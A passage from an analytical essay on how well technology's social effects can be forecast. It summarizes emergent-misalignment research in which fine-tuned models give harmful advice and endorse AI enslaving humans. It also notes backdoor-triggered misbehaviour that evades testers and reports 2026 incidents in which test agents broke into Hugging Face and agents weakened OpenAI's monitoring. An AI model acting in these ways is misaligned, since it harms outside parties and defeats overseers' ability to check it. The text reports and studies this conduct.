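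Other predictions about people's lives have gone better. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models reading essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict the writers' level of education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The paper cautions that the result might not apply to pupils today. Someone's level of education also reflects many years of schooling, so one bad term should affect it less than it affects that term's grades.

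None of these families was reacting to a new technology, so the Challenge is only indirect evidence about Ball's premise. It is most relevant where a few people, such as a judge deciding a copyright case or the founder of a company, could change the course of events. If 160 teams could not predict a teenager's grades from thousands of facts, a forecaster has little hope of predicting what a particular judge will do in ten years. Large groups are easier to predict because, as Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers can estimate a group's average well even when its members differ greatly.

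### Regular patterns in adoption and cost

People respond to some things about new technologies in a regular way. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn, which gave larger harvests than ordinary corn. In each state, the share of corn land under hybrid seed followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then fast, then levelling off. Farmers in Iowa switched early and quickly, and those in Alabama later and more slowly. Much of the difference depended on how profitable the new seed was in each place. Griliches could explain the pattern without knowing anything about individual farmers. His formula was the logistic curve:

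share of users = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share that the technology finally reaches, and the midpoint is the year in which it gets halfway there. The trouble for forecasters is that technologies with very different ceilings can look alike at first. Here are two imaginary ones with the same speed, 0.6. One will reach everybody and the other only a fifth of the population:

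| Year | Ceiling 100%, midpoint year 10 | Ceiling 20%, midpoint year 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 0.80% |
| 4 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% |
| 15 | 95% | 20% |

In year 4, no survey with a normal margin of error could distinguish the adoption curves. A forecaster can fit the curve with confidence only once growth has begun to slow, and by then much of the change has happened. The formula also describes only technologies that spread. In 2003, Zingo might have looked like the start of an S-curve, but too few London cab drivers signed up.

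Costs can be easier to forecast. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20 per cent each time the total number a factory had built doubled. If costs keep falling at that rate, ten doublings cut them to about 11 per cent of their starting level (0.8¹⁰). In 2013 a team led by the mathematician Béla Nagy used early data on 62 technologies to predict their later costs with several such formulas, and Wright's was the most accurate by a small margin. But the rate differs between technologies, so a forecaster needs some years of data before using the formula on a new one.

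Falling costs can also suggest what people will be able to buy. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He expected this to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and "personal portable communications equipment". That last category includes smartphones, and Moore named it 42 years before Apple announced the iPhone. But his article describes nothing like Uber, and he could not have predicted from chip prices how San Francisco would regulate taxis.

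Once a technology has begun to spread, curves like these help most in predicting how much it will be used and when, and much less in predicting what people will do with it, which Wells and Paul foresaw well. For AI, a forecaster might extrapolate the price of running a model or the share of firms that pay for one. Ball's premise is too strong if it covers those responses. It is much more plausible for the uses people invent, and for the reactions of people who never use the technology but have to live with it, as taxi drivers did with the smartphone.

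AI may also disturb the regularities themselves, because AI systems change in response to the people who use them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, give the example of recommendation systems, which shape what users like and then learn from what those users choose. People may also change their behaviour to get a better result from an algorithm that sorts them into categories, so its developers have to retrain it. Han and colleagues think that models from evolutionary biology and physics could help researchers anticipate where such loops lead, but they are proposing a research programme and have no forecasts yet. Griliches could treat the advantages of the seed he studied as given, because the seed did not change according to what each farmer did with it. Someone fitting the same curve to the adoption of an AI system would be tracking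 a product that its users keep changing.

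## Unexpected behaviour in AI models and groups of AI agents

Printing presses and phones worked as their makers intended, and the surprises came from how people used them. AI may add another source of surprise, because developers do not write a model's behaviour directly. They train a large language model to predict the next word in large amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers called parameters to improve the predictions. Then they test the model to find out what it can do. If the results often surprise them, anyone forecasting AI's effects on society has to allow for unexpected behaviour from the models as well as from the people who use them.

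### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied to AI Philip Anderson's argument that differences in quantity can become differences in kind. One of his examples was GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, although nobody had trained it to do that. Steinhardt concluded that trends in AI were breaking more and more often, which makes it harder to forecast by extending them. He conceded that his short list of examples was probably biased towards recent ones.

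Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters. Similarly, asking a model to work through a problem in steps didn't help until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

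GPT-3's developers underestimated what a larger model of similar design could do on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be to blame and proposed trying another. Google then built PaLM, which had much the same design but 540 billion parameters, and it did better than chance.

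Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a problem has a ten-digit answer and the examiner gives credit only if every digit is right. If a mistake in one digit doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, then:

chance that the whole answer is right = (accuracy per digit)¹⁰

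| Accuracy per digit | Average number of digits right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

A model whose accuracy per digit rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has learned a lot, but it still fails almost nine problems in ten. The much smaller improvement from 0.8 to 0.99 makes it fairly reliable. At 0.5, the model would probably get every problem wrong in a test of 100, so it would seem to have no ability.

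Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on GPT-3 models of several sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they kept the strict scoring but set many more problems. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92 per cent of the jumps appeared under two scoring methods that gave no credit for a near miss.

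Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six of the tests, they found that small models whose strict scores stayed near zero still improved on a smoother measure. But they could not tell from the smoother measure how large a model would have to be to answer correctly.

Later work suggests that some of the jumps are real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large sets of exam questions. Performance stayed flat until the models' errors in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then rose. The turning point remained under two measures that give partial credit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model cannot solve at all without a minimum number of layers, regardless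 of how the task is scored.

Researchers usually train one model of each size and draw a line through the results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models of each size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of different random starting points, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't, with few in between. The share of successes rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained a single model at each size would have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

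Forecasters could therefore estimate the odds that a model of a given size will have an ability and still not know whether the next one will have it. A company can't train its most expensive model hundreds of times, so nobody has tested whether the largest models vary this much. The experiments used toy models and small language models that the researchers had partly reset and retrained.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the famous examples, but a smooth curve helps a forecaster only if someone is already measuring the right thing. Nobody plotted correct digits per answer for GPT-3 until the jump had attracted attention. A person who needs a ten-digit sum also has no use for eight correct digits, so the model becomes useful quite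 suddenly even if its skill has grown slowly, and people respond to its usefulness.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that several studies use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have, whether or not it appeared suddenly. This is closer to the definition of emergent behaviour given at the start, which also requires that the developers did not expect it. In the best-documented example of such behaviour, a small amount of extra training triggered it, although more capable models showed it more strongly.

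### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the team first reported in February 2025. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests.

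The researchers then asked the retrained model eight ordinary questions that had nothing to do with programming. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. It advised a user who had had enough of her husband to consider a hitman. In other answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. A second copy of GPT-4o graded the answers for harmfulness and classed about 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers as misaligned, meaning that they went against what its developers and users would want. It classed none of the original model's answers as misaligned. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent, whereas weaker models hardly showed the effect. The researchers had selected the questions, so these figures do not show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary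 use.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The code alone therefore cannot explain the change. Betley and colleagues think the change depends on the intention that the answers seem to imply, since slipping a flaw into a stranger's program is malicious, unlike supplying one on request.

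*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a survey of experts, taken before the first results on emergent misalignment were published, showed that those results were highly unexpected. This is better evidence of failed foresight than any of the smartphone examples, because nobody had to reconstruct afterwards what the experts had believed. But it concerns only one experiment, and researchers had good reason to survey people about a result that had surprised them too.

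Within months, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance, rather than on bad code, produced the same kind of misbehaviour. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more of it than absurd advice. They then used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", was more active in the retrained models. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better.

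Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such patterns in four models with public parameters, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web pages of the kind used in training and found that the pages most closely linked to the patterns included stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model learns from human writing what nasty characters are like, and training it to give harmful answers in one subject strengthens the whole character, which then appears in other subjects.

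It is not settled how easily this misbehaviour can be removed. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless training examples were enough to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a model from the Chinese company Alibaba on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misbehaviour and even to prevent its return. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent quick recovery disappeared. They did reproduce the original effect, but concluded that it depends heavily on superficial features of the training data. Their model and data differed from OpenAI's, so their results are a reason for caution about the remedy but do not refute it.

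### Conventions that no single agent preferred

The experiments so far tested one model at a time. Companies increasingly run many AI agents that interact, and a group may behave in ways nobody would expect from its individual members.

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this with a simple naming game played by populations of 24 agents, all running on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions. Agents were not told that they belonged to a larger population, and nothing rewarded the population as a whole for agreeing.

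At first, most pairs of agents failed to match. But with three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, and the fourth took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. People do the same in laboratory versions of the game, so the agreement itself was not very surprising.

The choice of letter was more surprising, because populations settled on some letters much more often than others even though no letter was better. Individual agents' preferences explained some cases. When the researchers offered the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A and the population settled on A. But collective preferences also appeared when single agents had none. Given only Q and M, Meta's model Llama 3.1 chose Q 49.2 per cent of the time and M 50.8 per cent over 10,000 first moves, a difference small enough to be due to chance.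 Populations of the same model still favoured M.

The cause lay in how the agents responded to their records. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent with the reverse history, Q and then M, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. These figures would be the same if the model treated the letters alike. By the third interaction, agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time. After that, their successful matches were more often on M, which led them to choose it more, until all of them did.

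The bias was present in the individual model, but only in how it reacted to certain histories. A tester who asked a fresh agent for its preference would not have found the bias, even with 10,000 attempts. The researchers could find the cause in a single agent once they had seen the group's behaviour and knew which histories to check.

The researchers also tested how many stubborn agents, always playing the other letter, it took to overturn a convention. Earlier experiments with people had found that about 25 per cent of the group was needed. Among the AI populations, the share ranged from 2 per cent (roughly one agent in 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. Populations of Llama 3.1 sometimes dropped the less favoured letter without any stubborn agents. A tipping point measured in people, or in one AI model, would therefore have been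 a poor guide to the tipping point in another model.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models' training data probably described such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they gave a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and predicted quick agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they questioned identified it as a game between only two players. An agent following the usual advice for two players would stick to the first letter that worked, so different pairs would get stuck on different letters. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that the agents invented the idea of agreeing, but it does not explain why populations preferred M, because no textbook describes such a preference.

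Letters of the alphabet are very different from wages or news, and later studies have only begun to address that difference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction could strengthen an individual model's existing bias, override it or create a new one, and that the effect of adding agents was not proportional to their number. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) examined opinions rather than letters, in groups of 20 to 500 agents running on three models. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or increased slightly, while the agents' own leanings had less effect. Larger groups were therefore at least as likely as smaller ones to settle on a view that conflicted with those leanings.

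In the same study, however, a single type of curve from the physics of magnets described the groups at every size, so someone who had measured a group of 50 could have made a reasonable guess about a group of 500. As with the cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld blurred, a group can be regular in some respects even when its members are hard to follow.

But average behaviour may be harder to predict for AI agents than for people, because the agents' errors might not cancel out. If a thousand firms all use agents built on one model, a quirk like the preference for M could push them all in the same direction.

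### The flash crash and the incidents of 2026

Computer programs were interacting in ways that surprised their owners long before language models existed. For example, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Some shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly sold for one cent.

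According to the account American market regulators published that September, an investment company had started a program to sell futures contracts (bets on the future level of the stock market) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they ended up holding only about 200 more. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

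None of these programs could learn, and as far as the regulators could tell, each did what its owner had designed it to do. An expert who knew every program's rules might have spotted the danger of one that sells faster when other programs trade among themselves. But trading firms keep their programs secret, so nobody knew all the rules. This is a modern version of the scattered knowledge that Hayek described.

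The flash crash of May 2010 was partly foreseeable, since a presidential commission had already concluded that automatic selling rules worsened the crash of October 1987. Yet even with a full record of the trades, experts disagreed about what caused the 2010 crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with placing huge orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

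Today's agents are less transparent than the trading programs of 2010, and they can do more than buy and sell. The unexpected part of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was that no person had asked for an attack. In other incidents OpenAI disclosed that year, agents with routine assignments took steps nobody had requested, and some weakened the company's own monitoring. Safety researchers had warned for a decade that a system might pursue its assigned goal by harmful means. They were right about the kind of behaviour, but OpenAI could not tell from their warnings which task would trigger it or what the agents would break into.

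Most predictions about groups of agents are still hypothetical scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine an electricity network in which AI agents trade power for their owners. The agents might all rush to buy or sell at once, or learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. They do not estimate how likely these scenarios are.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compare AI agents to a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on bring back the catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Similarly, they argue, agents that respect human values could lose out to agents that don't, and making each agent safe would not make the group safe. The argument is plausible, but it undercuts their claim that nobody can predict such behaviour from the individual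 agents, because they predict it themselves. Economists have long known that rule-breaking tends to spread when rule-breakers make more money than everyone else.

### Whether testing can catch the surprises

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, thinks people worry too much about sudden surprises. In his 2024 letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he used the ten-digit example, which he compared to a combination lock, to argue that abilities grow gradually. He expected the same of the ability to deceive people. He was confident that there would be "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" as long as companies kept testing their systems and trying to provoke bad behaviour.

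Much of the evidence supports him. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment in an experiment, before anyone had reported harm from it, and soon had a partial explanation. The explanation also helped with prediction, as Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona pattern sometimes showed that training was going wrong before the model's answers did. Researchers can also rerun a model thousands of times with one detail changed, so surprises caused by models should be easier to investigate than those caused by people.

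Yet testers can only find the problems they test for. Before Betley and colleagues tried it, few people who trained a model on programming tasks had a reason to ask it about marriage. The researchers also trained models that misbehaved only when a request contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, and an examiner who didn't know the trigger would have passed them. Some models that had seemed unaffected gave harmful answers when asked to reply in the form of computer code.

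Even gradual change can be hard to foresee if nobody is tracking the thing that changes. The experts who failed to predict emergent misalignment needed the idea that bad code and bad advice might be connected, rather than a warning about a sudden jump.

Ng's argument also assumes that testing is safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so testing, which was supposed to reveal problems in advance, harmed an outside company. Better isolation of the test computers, an ordinary engineering task, might have prevented this without anyone foreseeing exactly what the agents would do.

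Testing will probably work least well for groups of agents. In the naming game, every agent ran on the same model and the researchers controlled all of them. A bank can test its own agents against copies of themselves, and perhaps against a few products already on sale, but not against the agents its competitors will introduce next year. The competitors will keep those agents' instructions secret, and will change them once they see what the bank's agents do.

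## How well AI's effects on society have been forecast so far

Laboratory tests show little about how a whole society will respond to AI, but some forecasts of that response are now old enough to check. Checking them directly tests Ball's second premise, that nobody can usefully forecast how people and institutions will respond to a technology. As with the smartphone, a forecaster may get the kind of effect right but misjudge its likelihood, size or date.

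### Forecasts about jobs from 2013 and 2016

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on these judgements and on ratings of how much each occupation relied on abilities such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, and counted anything above 70 per cent as high risk.

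Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was an estimate of the share of jobs that computers would be able to take over, perhaps within a decade or two. They wrote that they were not trying to predict how many jobs would disappear, and they left aside whether employers would find computers cheaper or governments would allow the change. Newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast of job losses. Ten years later, American unemployment was close to its lowest in half a century, which refutes the newspapers' version but not the estimate of what computers could do.

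Earlier forecasts of which jobs were at risk of automation can be compared with more recent studies. One earlier study found that risk generally fell as pay and education rose. It gave accountants a 94 per cent chance of automation, translators 38 per cent, and writers only about 4 per cent. *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) notes that earlier studies expected routine and manual work to face the higher risk, and that recent AI challenges their conclusions. *Exposure to artificial intelligence in Canadian jobs* (2024) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI generally require more education. But "exposure", like the earlier risk estimates, is a judgement about what machines can do, so these studies show that expert opinion has changed, which is weaker evidence about the forecasts' accuracy than a count of lost jobs.

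In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said AI would obviously read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training posts in radiology, and radiology was one of the best-paid specialties in medicine. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had been talking only about reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

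He correctly foresaw the kind of ability AI would gain, since software now reads some types of scan as well as specialists do. But he wrongly inferred that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and the number of scans has kept growing. In a survey of Canadian medical students a couple of years after his remark, some said worry about AI had put them off radiology. If many more had been put off, the forecast would have made the shortage of radiologists worse, which is the sort of influence that interested Merton.

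### Young workers since ChatGPT

Forecasts about AI and jobs are hard to grade because economists disagree about what has happened. The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives their main figure:

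0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was about 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. The gap for young people arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them for the exposed jobs, not because more of them left or were dismissed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. Among firms with records back to 2018, they found a difference of 18 percentage points between young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and those in the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. These results are hard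 to interpret because the adjustment for education might remove either a rival explanation or part of AI's own effect, which one would expect to be largest in graduate jobs.

The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and the exposed occupations had begun to diverge from the others before ChatGPT was released, particularly during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, think the most plausible explanation is something other than AI. But young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's model Claude rather than use it as an assistant. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that difference. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

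French records resemble the American ones. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 per cent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed between November 2022 and March 2026. The exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, now hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year on permanent contracts.

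But permanent contracts also ended 23 per cent less often in the most exposed occupations and 6 per cent less often in the least exposed. Firms hired fewer young people, while those already employed stayed longer, which helps explain why Bergeaud and colleagues found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Anyone who tracked or predicted only redundancies would have missed this change.

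In Canada, by contrast, the hiring rate for young workers fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs AI might most easily take over. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports a Statistics Canada analysis of labour force surveys, which compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the rate fell from 4 to 3.3 per cent in the jobs with little exposure, a drop of roughly 18 per cent, and from 3.2 to 3 per cent in the most exposed jobs, a drop of about 6 per cent.

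Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell further, from 2.5 to 1.9 per cent. But Tahsin Mehdi, an economist who co-wrote the study, told CityNews that it had been above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration also affected Canadian hiring. The Bank of Canada, however, found that the risk of unemployment had risen in occupations highly exposed to AI because unemployed people found it harder to get hired, though it measured that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

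The three countries' results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Canada's youngest group, for instance, includes teenagers who work in shops, and a hiring rate can fall while employment rises. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on jobs, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it.

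Even so, it is possible to judge one recent forecast provisionally. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. If the Stanford economists' gap is mostly due to AI, he named the right group, though hiring had already slowed when he spoke. The effect so far is far smaller than he described, but his five years run until May 2030. His forecast can't be judged on likelihood, because he said only that this "could" happen. Employers expect a milder effect. Genre and Parpais report that about 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

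### Ball's remark about joblessness

Ball said at Harvard that people who believe machines will displace humans would have expected today's AI to cause more unemployment than it has. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thought they would also have expected humans to have lost much more control over events. His remarks imply that forecasters tend to overestimate disruption. He conceded that he could be wrong about the future, particularly if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people.

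Ball's remark is about a forecast that those people never made, so it can't be checked directly. The closest thing to a record is a survey, published in August 2014, in which the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Of these experts, 48 per cent expected a net loss and 52 per cent did not. The majority seem to have been right. This gives Ball some support, since nearly half of the experts expected too much displacement even without being told how capable the machines would become.

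An expert could also have given the right answer in 2014 by making two mistakes that cancelled out. Someone who expected AI to improve slowly, but expected each improvement to eliminate many jobs, would have predicted roughly the employment that followed. Some early climate models got the temperature right in this way, and Hausfather and colleagues could detect it because the modellers had recorded how much greenhouse gas they assumed. Employment forecasters have rarely recorded an equivalent statement, such as "if machines can do most of an accountant's tasks, the number of accountants will fall by a third". Frey and Osborne estimated only what machines would be able to do, and Hinton made a single guess that combined what machines would be able to do with the effect on jobs.

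### The elections of 2024

Countries with about half the world's people held national elections in 2024. In a survey the World Economic Forum published that January, experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The Forum warned that AI would make false information easier to produce. The same month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

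Later assessments found much less AI deception than people had feared. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 27 pieces of deceptive AI content that spread widely during that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the political misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around major elections, although Meta has an interest in reporting a low figure. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and judged that half were not meant to deceive. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI.

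Counting fakes doesn't measure their influence, and researchers can't count fakes sent privately. But the worst fears were about something large and visible, which did not happen.

At least three researchers had expected this. In October 2023 Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier published an article arguing that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that there were already more false stories than anyone could read, and that these had limited effect because few people wanted them, so more and better fakes would change little. Their forecast of how people would respond to the technology, published before the event, was about right on size and date. It counts against the second premise, but only modestly, because they predicted little change, and a forecast that the next election will be like the last one is usually right.

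### Companionship, therapy and homework

People now use chatbots for company and emotional support, an idea that dates back to the first chatbot. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. He was dismayed when people confided in it. His secretary, who knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Also in 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues suggested that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to machines, warned in *Alone Together* (2011) that people would come to prefer undemanding machines to other people.

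In December 2021, eleven months before ChatGPT appeared, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks of language models. One was that people would treat a chatbot as a person because it talked like one, and would trust it too much or tell it things they would otherwise keep private.

So several people foresaw this kind of use, but they gave no probabilities or dates, and how common it is remains uncertain. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. That same year, researchers working with OpenAI classified a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that only 1.9 per cent concerned relationships or personal reflection. Both figures may be right, because the charity defined companions broadly and counted people, while the researchers counted messages, and 1.9 per cent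 of the messages from some 700 million weekly users can still involve millions of people. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 contributors, describe the harms to users' mental health as growing and call for trials to measure them.

The warning about schoolwork was more exact. OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed "fraudulent academic essay writing" among the model's possible misuses. Hardly any students would have known about it. In *AI Is Not Our Destiny. You Are*, Furman (2026) told Harvard's graduating class that they probably had no idea GPT-3 existed when they arrived in August 2022. ChatGPT came out before the end of their first term. By 2024, according to Pew, 26 per cent of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork, twice the share in 2023.

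OpenAI's researchers had warned about dishonesty, but another worry is that students who use AI honestly will learn less. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems than pupils without one, but did 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Pupils who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did not do worse in the exam. The effect of AI on learning therefore depends on choices that teachers and software companies had not yet made in 2020.

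Lists of risks make foresight look easier than it is, because adding an item is easy and a list without probabilities can hardly be wrong. The same passage about GPT-3 also mentioned spam, phishing and abuse of legal processes, so a school that read it in 2020 would not have known which risk to prepare for, or when.

### Forecasting tournaments on AI

A better test would ask the same people many questions in advance and have them answer with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament of this kind between June and October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

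By 2025 the institute could score some of the forecasts. On four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the experts about 25 per cent. The superforecasters saw a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts an 8.6 per cent chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. Professional forecasters whom Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 also underestimated progress. They expected the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems to be about 13 per cent by June 2022, but it was 50 per cent.

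These questions were all about capability, the easier part to predict in Ball's iPhone example. Yet good forecasters have badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. Even a forecaster with a perfect theory of how society responds to AI would therefore have gone wrong, by applying the theory to machines much weaker than the real ones.

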